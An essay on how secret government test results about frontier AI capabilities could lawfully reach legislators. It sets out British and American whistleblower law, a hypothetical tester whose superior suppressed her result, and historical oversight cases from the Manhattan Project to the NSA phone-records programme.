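Britain gives insiders fewer lawful ways to reach a legislator. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. His defence relied on a phrase in the secrets law of the time about the interest of the state. The Official Secrets Act 1989, which replaced that law, has no public-interest defence.

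Under the 1989 Act, members of the intelligence services, and others whom a minister has formally notified, commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence without authority. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure caused damage, though they generally do for other officials and government contractors. The maximum sentence is two years.

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper, argued that the Official Secrets Act 1989 violated his right to free expression. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument in *R v Shayler* (2002), reasoning that he could have taken his concerns to senior officials, the police or ministers, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an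 independent commissioner to receive complaints. Parliament replaced other secrets laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act in place.

American law has no public-interest defence for leaking defence secrets either, and its maximum sentence is five times as long as Britain's. But America has a statutory procedure, which Britain lacks, that can take an employee's classified complaint to legislators. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute who gave her member of Parliament a secret result would take the same sort of risk as Ponting, and the law no longer contains the words he relied on in his defence.

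### The tester whose result disappeared

In variant C, a superior who hopes for a job with the developer suppressed the tester's result. This is easier to report than variant A because she can complain about his conduct without having to argue about the model. Suppressing a test result for private advantage is probably an abuse of authority. If he is a federal employee and has begun negotiating for the job, his part in the decision may also be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 208, the main conflict-of-interest statute.

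She doesn't need to prove his motive. The original result and the report without it should be enough for a reasonable belief that something is wrong, and she should present the job as a suspected motive. She can still go to an inspector general despite his warning to keep quiet, because a cleared inspector general investigating the missing result needs to know about it.

If she works on an NSA contract, she can go to the agency's inspector general under section 3234. She should say explicitly that she is reporting an urgent concern and wants it to reach Congress, since otherwise the office may treat it as an ordinary complaint with no deadline. The agency's lawyers may reply that testing a commercial model isn't an intelligence activity. Her best answer is to explain how the agency uses the results, if she knows.

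If she works for CAISI, she can go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, and section 4712 protects her. The urgent concern procedure isn't available, but the general law on inspectors general has a similar mechanism. An inspector general who judges a problem to be particularly serious or flagrant must report it immediately to the head of the department, who then has seven days to send the report to Congress.

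Section 4712 also lists members of Congress as recipients, but it gives her no right to disclose classified information. She could take an unclassified complaint about her superior's conduct to a legislator, but she should first get advice on whether she can describe the altered report without revealing the result. If she wants to discuss the details with her lawyer, the lawyer needs a clearance too.

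The trusted partners get the model in 16 days, but the urgent concern procedure allows 14 days for the inspector general and seven more for the agency head. Even if everyone obeys the law, Congress might not hear about the missing result until five days after the partners get the model. She should therefore file at once, put the release date in the first line and ask the inspector general not to use the full 14 days.

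She shouldn't copy the result or take notes home, because that could make her the subject of the investigation. She can write her complaint on a classified system, say where the original file is and who can alter it, and ask the inspector general to preserve it.

If her superior asks her employer to move her to other work, she should record when she first reported the result to him, because that report may count as a protected disclosure under section 3234 even though making it was part of her job.

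Someone who has filed an urgent concern complaint may also tell a member or employee of either intelligence committee that she filed it, and on what date. She can't describe the contents, but the committee would know when the 21 days run out. Nobody in Congress seems to have been able to track that deadline while the complaint about Gabbard sat in a vault.

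## What happened when earlier secret programmes were hidden or shared

Officials who keep a secret from Congress usually say that legislators would leak it, and legislators tend to reply that officials are hiding a mistake or a crime. Four American programmes provide some evidence about who was right. Officials hid two of them from nearly all of Congress and shared the other two with selected committees.

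### The Manhattan Project

The US Army's project to build an atomic bomb began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war production, and his investigators started asking about Hanford, an enormous plant near Pasco, Washington, that would make plutonium. On June 17 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman and told him the plant was part of an important secret development. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed at once.

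A month later Truman wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. His repeating this in an ordinary letter rather supports Stimson's caution. When Truman asked about waste at Hanford again in March 1944, Stimson refused to let Truman's staff in and called him "a nuisance" in his diary.

Stimson could put off a senator, but he still needed money from Congress. In February 1944 he and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House, and in June they briefed four senators. They explained the project's purpose and cost, and the leaders agreed to get the money through without a debate. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million that year in an innocuous clause.

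Statecraft says eight legislators knew, one more than attended those briefings. The number depends on what counts as knowing. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, described getting the funds while keeping the secret as a "constant problem". He wrote that the money came from the budgets for army engineering and for speeding up war production. In secret sessions, he had told a House appropriations subcommittee that the project was the reason those budgets were so large, but he had described it only in general terms. The subcommittee's members therefore knew that something very expensive was under way, though perhaps not what it was.

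Some legislators wanted more than that. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalls advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman from visiting Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. In May 1945 the Army let five members of the House Appropriations Committee tour the site.

The case for secrecy was strong because the country was at war and its scientists feared that Germany might build a bomb first. No briefed legislator is known to have leaked the secret, but Soviet spies inside the project, whom American codebreakers later identified, were giving Moscow far more information than Congress received from Stimson.

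Truman became president on April 12, 1945, and received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb thirteen days later. He had twice tried to investigate the project before then. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, so he had less than four months to think about it. Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb until after it was used.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

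After the war Congress wanted a permanent role in decisions about atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave responsibility for it to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the agency. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the same phrase now used for the duty to inform the intelligence committees.

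The committee had nine members from each house. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it averaged about 20 staff at a time when most committees could hire only four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow the AEC's experts. From 1951 the AEC had to put any plan to exchange secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to inform the committee about its atomic work, and told every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

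These rights mattered little for some years because the committee was fairly passive. In late 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, it began pressing the AEC to expand its programmes. Observers have credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it.

The committee also won its main fight over information. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953, withheld some material, arguing that sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. The committee's Democrats fought him bitterly, and in 1958 he declined another term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor after the nominee assured it that he shared its view of how to run the AEC.

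The rest of Congress learned very little. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

Symington was also shocked by the committee's relations with the people it oversaw, and particularly disturbed by the influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of nuclear-powered ships. Years earlier another member, Craig Hosmer, had complained that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

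In the 1970s, as commercial reactors spread, critics said the committee was promoting an industry it should have been supervising. The campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. Both houses voted to abolish the committee in August 1977, and the law doing so took effect that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* still requires the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to inform Congress, but through the ordinary committees that have jurisdiction over them.

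The committee's members believed in nuclear power from the start, and for years they were almost the only legislators who could see the evidence. When they were too generous to a reactor programme, few colleagues knew enough to object. The committee's access and expert staff probably didn't cause these mistakes. A second committee with the same access might have caught some of them, but the arrangement would have lost some of the secrecy and speed that made it attractive.

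### Iran-Contra

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Officials used some of the profits to arm the contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had cut off military aid.

On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a covert action finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) shows that he cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and ordered the CIA director not to report it to Congress "until I otherwise direct". A CIA lawyer's first draft had included the usual instruction to notify the intelligence committees. The agency's general counsel then added, as an alternative, an instruction not to notify them.

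Many other people knew about the arms sales, including the Israeli officials who had proposed them, the Iranian officials who were buying the missiles, and the private businessmen who handled the money. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Secretary of Defense knew about the sales and objected to them, although colleagues later hid much of the operation from Shultz. Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, testified that his support for the contras was well known to the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua.

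North and his superior, John Poindexter, said they had feared leaks. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) rejected this explanation. They pointed out that the intelligence committees already received highly classified information about other covert actions, and concluded that White House staff had really feared "a storm of outrage". Republicans in the minority saw mistakes in judgment rather than a conspiracy or a constitutional crisis.

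The sales freed three hostages, but kidnappers in Lebanon took three more Americans in the autumn of 1986. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings that November. North and Poindexter destroyed documents, and officials gave Congress false accounts. *Iran-Contra Report Castigates Reagan*, by Lardner and Pincus, reported the independent counsel's conclusion that officials had deliberately deceived Congress and the public. The counsel found no credible evidence that Reagan himself had broken a criminal law. He won eleven convictions, including guilty pleas, but appeals courts overturned two of them and President George H. W. Bush pardoned several people.

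The investigating committees thought that the intelligence committees, if told, would probably have joined the two secretaries in objecting. That view is unsurprising from legislators, and Reagan might have overruled the intelligence committees as he had overruled Shultz. But a committee could have questioned witnesses under oath about where the profits went, or cut off the money, which a cabinet member couldn't do.

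Secrecy also weakened control within the executive branch. The CIA helped with a missile shipment in November 1985, before any presidential finding authorised it, and argued that later approval made this legal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, Senate staff replied that this reasoning would let an agency tell the president about an operation only when it was too late to undo.

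### The bulk telephone records programme

The NSA's collection of telephone records lasted for years even though many legislators knew about it. From 2006 a secret court ordered telephone companies to give the agency records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The orders relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that terrorists would change how they communicated if they learned of the programme.

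The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings. In 2009 and 2011, before Congress voted to renew the law, the Justice Department also prepared classified papers for other members to read. In 2011, the House intelligence committee did not forward the letter offering the paper, so many newly elected representatives voted without knowing what they were renewing.

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act and objected to it. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out about it. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, so hardly anyone who didn't already know understood his warning.

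Wyden had a formal way to make the secret public, but he didn't have the votes. Either intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information it holds if it decides that disclosure would serve the public interest, and if the executive objects, the full chamber decides (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Wyden could also have read the secret out in the Senate, as Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers, but he would have risked expulsion.

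At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and afterwards asked him to correct his answer, but he left it on the public record. Senators who had attended the secret briefings had reason to know the answer was false, but none said so in public.

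In June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters the court order. Clapper first said he had tried to give the least untruthful answer he could, and later that he had been thinking of a different programme. Nobody prosecuted him. An opinion piece from AEI, a Washington think tank, called the answer a lie that took power from the people's representatives and left it with the intelligence agencies. Clapper's motive is debatable, but either way he left members of Congress without access with a false answer on the record, which their colleagues with access couldn't contradict.

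The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, credits Snowden's disclosure with prompting public outcry and legal reform. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection under that section the next month.

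Committees meeting in secret had allowed the programme to continue for seven years, and Congress ended it within two years of the public finding out. The board and the court examined the programme's value and legality and judged it poorly on both, so Congress was not necessarily just giving in to an angry public. The secret briefings had evidently given Congress the facts but little chance to test them. Snowden's method also had a drawback, since he took many documents about spying on foreign targets as well.

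### Do legislatures leak?

Legislators do leak secrets. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said on television that American scientists were trying to build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. He said this while complaining about scientists who wanted to share secrets. Carelessness can do as much damage as talking. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The committee's staff had sent it to him to check.

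The Pike report of 1976 is probably the most famous leak blamed on Congress. A House committee led by Otis Pike had spent months investigating the intelligence agencies, and its recommendations included creating a permanent House intelligence committee and publishing intelligence budget totals. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to keep the report secret until the president had cleared it. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, already had a copy and gave it to the *Village Voice*, which printed much of it in February. The House ethics committee investigated for months without finding Schorr's source. Executive agencies also had copies, so it isn't certain that the leak came from Congress.

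Later cases involved people with unusually good access. In September 1988 the Speaker of the House, Jim Wright, told reporters that CIA officials had testified about provoking Nicaragua's government. The index in the Congressional Record's *Classified Information* lists weeks of House debate about his remarks. In June 2002 journalists learned of two intercepted messages soon after the NSA's director had described them at a closed hearing. Investigators suspected a senator, who denied being the source, and prosecutors charged nobody. In 2018 the former security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with a reporter, but prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

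It is harder to find out whether Congress leaks more than the executive does. The available counts mostly don't separate the two:

- The FBI identified 14 suspects in five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010). The bureau thought indictments so difficult to obtain that agencies should consider punishing leakers themselves. Such a small number of identified suspects says little about the leakers who escaped.
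- Senate committee staff counted 125 news articles containing sensitive leaks between January 20 and May 25, 2017, about one a day, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. That measures how much leaked, and anonymous sources make it difficult to say where it came from.
- A Senate study of how the chamber handled secrets found "no indication of any breach or attempted breach", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The Senate was judging itself, and an official who described the study still had "a gut feeling" that too many of its staff held clearances.

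Most leaks probably come from the executive branch, because far more people have access to secrets there than in Congress. In the mid-1980s, more than four million Americans had some access to government secrets, about 1.5 million of them at contractors, according to *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*. Between 125,000 and 185,000 could see the most sensitive material. Congress has 535 members and far fewer cleared staff. Even if each of these members and staff were ten times as likely to leak as each cleared official, the officials would produce many more leaks.

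This arithmetic should reassure an official deciding whether to brief a committee less than it seems to, because the risk added by the extra listeners depends on who they are and what they want. *The Problem of Leaks*, a paper in the CIA's files, lists the desire to influence policy inside the executive and the desire to sway Congress or the public among the main motives for leaking. A legislator who opposes a programme has the second motive, and so does an official who supports it and wants it funded.

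In the autumn of 1985 the CIA's director, William Casey, accused the Senate Intelligence Committee of leaking. The committee's senior Democrat, Patrick Leahy, answered that the administration was the source, as the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks* reported. Its Republican chairman, Dave Durenberger, largely agreed. Connell (1986), in *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks*, quotes him complaining in September 1986 that officials had disclosed secrets while trying to build support for bombing Libya and arming the contras. Durenberger said that Casey himself had left a White House briefing and revealed that Russian pilots were flying reconnaissance aircraft in Nicaragua. He added that the committees were often "cut out of the information loop" over leaks they had nothing to do with.

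CIA director William Casey hid the Iran operation from the Senate Intelligence Committee, then chaired by David Durenberger. Both Congress and the administration were also implicated in leaks. Senator Patrick Leahy left the committee in January 1987 after letting a reporter see its unclassified draft report on Iran-Contra, which the committee had voted not to release. That summer Oliver North, a former White House aide, told Congress that legislators had leaked details of the capture of the *Achille Lauro* hijackers. *Newsweek* then named North as its source for those details.

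### Does oversight make a country weaker?

A government could accept some leaks if oversight improved its decisions. In *Democracy declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi compares democracies with one another to find out whether it does. He argues that a democracy needs secrets to compete with its rivals, but its leaders can use the same secrecy to hide incompetence or corruption. Citizens who suspect this may refuse to support a policy even when the threat is real. Colaresi argues that oversight after the fact can ease the problem, because leaders who expect someone to open the files later have less reason to abuse secrecy, and the public has more reason to trust them.

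To test the argument, he compared how countries with stronger and weaker oversight did in international crises. He judged oversight by whether legislators could obtain secret information, whether freedom of information laws covered national security records, and how well the law protected the press. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) quotes his main result, that democracies with strong oversight win more of their crises against non-democracies than democracies whose executives can keep secrets more freely.

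This counts against the claim that oversight cripples a country, but it doesn't prove that oversight helps countries win crises. Countries with strong legislatures may also be richer, have better allies or choose their fights more carefully. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they can measure them. Legal powers are also an imperfect measure of how much oversight legislators actually exercise. In 1986, two US congressional intelligence committees had strong legal rights to information, but the White House didn't tell them about its secret arms sales to Iran.

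Colaresi's argument is mainly about review after the event. It supports keeping a full record that officials can't alter and letting outsiders read it once the danger has passed. It gives less support to telling a committee everything immediately, and it doesn't cover how long outsiders should have to wait.

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference with AI is that private companies build the most capable models and know things about them that the government's testers don't. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, so Stimson could end a Senate inquiry with a telephone call. If an official turned away an inquiry today, the committee could question the developer instead, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff without waiting for an agency to do it. This makes it harder for the executive to keep a capability from Congress altogether, but it also means that Congress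 may first hear about it from a company with a commercial interest in it.

Congress's control of funding gives it less leverage over AI than it had over the atomic bomb in 1944. Stimson briefed the seven leaders because he couldn't finish the bomb without their help funding it. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, and the government's civilian testing unit is tiny, so officials have no comparable need to explain what the models can do. Congress would have to give them a reason to disclose it, for example by making an agency's funding depend on disclosure.

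AI capabilities also change within months. The joint committee took almost three years to learn its job, and the telephone programme ran under court orders for seven years before the public heard of it. A committee that took three years to learn about AI would be studying models no longer in use. Even a short delay can make a capability finding useless to legislators, particularly when a developer plans to share the model with outside partners within 30 days.

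The speed also weakens the case for long secrecy. Details of how to build a bomb stayed dangerous for decades, but a finding that one model can break into a hardened network will probably matter less once several competitors sell models that can do the same. An agency could release the finding after six months and still protect the test methods, which could stay sensitive for longer.

Of these leaks, Johnson's remark on television is the most like leaking a finding about AI capabilities. He gave away no design, but he told the world what American scientists believed might be possible and were trying to do. Rivals can learn from that alone, and some would try harder. AI companies often announce such things themselves when they release a model, so a legislator's leak may reveal them only a few weeks early. Those weeks still matter if defenders are using them to repair their networks.

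Expertise would be the easiest part of the old arrangements to copy. The leaders whom Stimson briefed had to take his word for what the bomb would do, and Wyden's colleagues heard about the telephone programme mostly from the people who ran it. The joint committee had about 20 staff, some of whom could read a technical report and dispute its findings. A committee overseeing AI would need staff who could do the same with test results. It would also need at least one member who didn't want the AI industry to grow as fast as possible.

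## The arguments for telling and for withholding

Suppose the tester's agency decides to keep her result from Congress. It could announce that it had found something serious in a model and would say no more, or it could keep the test secret too. Legislators wouldn't learn the details either way, but after an announcement they would know which agency to ask.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow when outsiders know it exists, and deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. He took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied them to private dealings such as contracts. In one of his examples, an agency withholds photographs of abused detainees. If people know the agency has the photographs, they can sue for their release or vote against the government for hiding them. If nobody outside the agency knows the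 photographs exist, the agency never has to defend its decision to withhold them.

Most government secrets lie between deep and shallow. Pozen judges a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they find out. In his example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome more than telling many more CIA officers, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal.

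By these measures, the US testing framework is a fairly shallow secret. The public knows it exists, and a nonprofit has sued for its text. The test results are a deeper secret, since neither the government nor a developer has to disclose that a model has been reviewed. Pozen points out that freedom of information requests and lawsuits work badly against deep secrets, because a requester must describe the record she wants.

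Condon, a law professor, warns that a shallow secret can still hide a crime. In variant C, where a superior suppressed the tester's result, everyone might know the review took place and still have no reason to doubt its conclusion.

### Holding officials to account

People can't hold officials to account for decisions they have never heard of. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) makes this argument about Poland, whose leaders helped the United States with its secret rendition programme (the transfer of terrorism suspects outside the normal legal process). The leaders thought the alliance protected Poland against Russia. Perhaps it did, but Polish voters had no chance to decide whether that protection justified taking part in the programme.

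One reply is that voters can agree to secrecy in general without knowing each secret. Pozen accepts this for shallow secrets. If the public authorises officials to keep certain kinds of secret and can later review what they did, the secrecy has democratic backing. He doubts that anyone can meaningfully consent to secrets whose existence they can never discover. For AI testing, the consent is weak anyway, because the framework rests on an executive order and Congress has never voted on it.

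In 1996, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson proposed a test for acceptable secrecy. Officials may hide the details of a policy if they disclose the policy itself and the fact that they are hiding details. They must also justify the secrecy publicly, so that citizens can debate it in advance and review the details later. Kant had proposed a similar test, under which a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test applies to the principle behind an action rather than the action itself, so it permits some secrets.

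The secret list of trusted partners, who get early access to a covered model, does fairly well on Gutmann and Thompson's test, because the public knows that such partners exist and can see why a thief would want their names. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing does badly, because no official has publicly confirmed or defended it. The framework is harder to judge. The government has named the legal exemptions it relies on, but it has withheld the draft order it cited about its legal authority.

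In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar objects that explaining a secret can give it away. Only the executive can judge that danger, so officials who are abusing secrecy can refuse to explain, or give reasons too general to be useful. He compares relying on their explanations to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

Sagar's example is the total US intelligence budget, which the government had refused to publish for decades. William Colby, a former CIA director, had told Congress that publishing even a single figure would soon lead to a description of the agency's activities. Congress required publication of the total in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, and the government has published it every year since while keeping most of the breakdown secret. Colby's prediction seems to have been wrong, which lends some support to Sagar's complaint about letting officials judge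 the harm of disclosure.

Thompson conceded in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that some policies work only if nobody knows about them. Pozen imagines a health agency that has found a new virus and doesn't yet know how it spreads. The agency says nothing because an early announcement might cause panic over something harmless. The tester's superiors could make the same argument for withholding a result they have had only two weeks to check.

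Pozen replies that the health agency knows a lot about viruses but has no special skill in weighing panic against people's chance to take precautions. If it tells nobody, it makes that decision for the whole country. Similarly, an AI testing agency can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but that doesn't qualify it to decide alone whether hospitals should get a warning.

### Legislators who don't know what exists

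Congress can't act on a capability it hasn't heard of. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He warns that, without a view into AI development, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release.

By then it may be too late to do much. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but someone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one has found a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants developers to report capabilities and incidents to the government before officials are sure they need to act.

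In variant A, where the model is dangerous and everyone has been candid, some officials know about the danger. But under the June 2026 order, the testers have no power to stop a developer from releasing its model, though Congress could create one. If the finding stays with people who can measure the danger but can't restrain it, the government is only slightly better off than if it had never run the test.

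Readers may accept Barnett's point about timing even if they reject his larger plan, which includes an international ban on training above a set amount of computing power. A better objection is that test scores are hard to interpret. Barnett himself notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that a score is difficult to translate into a level of risk. Legislators could spend heavily on the wrong defences because of one impressive result.

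Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government project to build very advanced AI could reduce that danger by requiring staff to report a capability at a level well below the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Leaders would get more false alarms, but they would also have time to check them.

Officials can report quickly without going public. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even with a fast warning, Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the sixteen days before the trusted partners get the model. But its leaders could use that time to question the developer or press agencies to warn the operators of vulnerable networks.

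### Secrecy as a source of power

An official who holds secret information can also use it to win arguments. Sagar describes how Alberto Gonzales, then Attorney General, defended warrantless surveillance by saying it had helped protect the country from terrorist attacks, but he couldn't give examples because the programme was secret. Nobody outside could check whether he was right. But if citizens refused to believe all such claims, Sagar notes, there would be little point in authorising the government to keep secrets.

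AI testing creates the same opportunity. When the administration made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models, the government's test results may have given it excellent reasons to do so. But an administration that wanted to punish one developer or help another could issue the same order and hint at similar evidence. Legislators couldn't tell these cases apart without some access to the results.

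Developers can also gain from secrecy, because a company that knows what its next model can do has an advantage over legislators who are still considering the previous one. Barnett expects AI companies to become politically powerful and to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI.

So far this argument is about the opportunity for abuse, since no public evidence shows that an American official or developer has used a secret capability finding to seize power or ruin a rival. Telling Congress also gives legislators secrets they could misuse. Sagar worries that overseers from the president's party will hide its abuses, while those from the other party will reveal embarrassing secrets to hurt it, even when the secrecy was justified. Telling members of both parties at the same time would make either abuse harder, though it wouldn't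 help if both parties wanted the same developer's money.

### What a finding could give an attacker

True information can do harm in the wrong hands. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called this an information hazard in 2011 and distinguished several kinds. The design of a weapon is a data hazard, because someone could follow it. Just the idea that a weapon is possible can also be a hazard, because people then know what to try. Drawing attention to a danger can be harmful even when the facts are already public.

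Warnings about a weapon can draw attention to it, as al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons shows. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. A senator who repeatedly warned on television that AI could black out a city might give criminals the idea.

Intelligence services also collect harmless-looking fragments of information and fit them together, which Pozen calls mosaic-making. A foreign service that knew the date of a test, the size of the testing team and the name of a worried committee member might work out which company to steal from.

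These are good reasons to be careful with the public but weaker reasons to keep the finding from a cleared committee. A closed briefing doesn't give criminals ideas unless someone leaks it, though legislators do sometimes leak. Pozen also points out that fear of mosaics has no natural limit, because almost any fact might help somebody. Citizens and allies also assemble mosaics, and they sometimes notice a problem that officials missed.

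### Cooperation and unfinished inquiries

If a newspaper reports a tester's result, developers might withdraw from the voluntary tests. The public would then know more about one model, but the government would know less about several future ones. An official who leaks may never notice this loss, because she can't observe tests that don't take place.

Pozen's view of confidential advice suggests a partial answer. Officials can speak frankly in a meeting if they trust that its contents will stay private, even when everyone knows the meeting happened. Developers may likewise care more about protecting their designs than about hiding that a test took place. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff on their own cyber-capable models in April 2026, so they can hardly object to Congress knowing about such capabilities at all, though they may well object to an account they don't control. If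 a company would stop cooperating because a cleared committee had received an accurate result, the government should ask how useful that cooperation was.

Telling investigators too early, or letting them act too early, can damage an inquiry. In September 2009 the FBI was secretly watching Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. City detectives showed his photograph to an imam they used as a source, and the imam warned him. Zazi and his accomplices got rid of their explosives, and he flew home to Colorado. Prosecutors still convicted him, but investigators had lost the chance to keep watching him in secret.

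The same could happen in variant B, where the developer lied to the government. If an agent called the company before anyone had secured its files, the engineers' records from the spring might disappear. This is a reason to tell a prosecutor or inspector general before telling anyone who might alert the company, and to let them decide when others can know. This risk doesn't justify silence in variant A, where there is no inquiry to spoil.

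### Who has the authority to decide

A tester can't declassify her own result. Under Executive Order 13526, that power belongs mainly to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, and others with delegated authority. The order recognises that the public interest in disclosure may sometimes outweigh the need for protection, but it leaves that judgement to the head of the agency or a senior official. The tester can ask them to consider the question.

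Sagar argues that officials control secrets on behalf of the voters who elected the president, while nobody elected the leaker or the reporter who receives the leak. When they publish a secret, they replace a public authority's judgment with their own, and a law allowing this would in effect legalise insubordination. Readers also can't check an anonymous source. Judith Miller of *The New York Times* relied on such sources for reports about Iraqi weapons that helped make the case for war, but no such weapons were found.

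Sagar leaves open whether leaks do more good than harm. He notes that Americans learned about warrantless surveillance and secret renditions from newspapers, after official checks had failed to reveal them. Other journalists later exposed faults in Miller's reporting, so a competitive press can correct some of its own mistakes.

He also considers requiring insiders to report only to official overseers. Citizens would then have to trust the overseers, who also work in secret. That is a serious problem, but his complaint about unelected insiders would mostly not apply. Voters elected the members of the intelligence committees, and Congress created the inspectors general. A tester who reports to them through the proper channel is asking someone with public authority to decide.

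### Ten officials and one secret

Letting each tester decide whether to publish is dangerous, even if every tester is honest and wants only the common good. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgment, the group will take the step more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefits can take it alone.

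Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that ten officials know it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

With twenty officials it rises to about 88%, although none of them has become any less careful.

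Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A tester who feels sure she should publish might ask why nine colleagues with the same information have not, since they may lack courage or may have noticed something she missed.

The 65% figure depends on the officials making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication will be closer to 10%. The curse also applies only when publication is a mistake. If publication would help, having ten people who can do it makes it more likely that one of them will.

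The EA Forum lists leaks about weapons technology among its examples of the unilateralist's curse. It suggests deciding as a group, talking to others first or deferring to their judgment. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a general principle that discourages people from acting alone. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, replies that history doesn't support this principle and that the paper admits this. Dissidents have often been right, and a rule that stopped every reckless leaker would also have stopped some of those dissidents.

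Reporting to an authorised recipient is one way to follow the Forum's advice. If the ten officials would report to an inspector general instead of publishing, there is still a 65% chance that at least one makes a mistaken report, but the inspector general can question the other nine before acting. Suppose she considers the matter once and also has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication, independently of them. The chance of a harmful publication is then 65% of 10%, or about 6.5%, which is lower than the 10% chance if a single official had known the secret and decided alone. This works only if her office keeps the secret, because a report to an office that leaks everything it receives is little better than publication.

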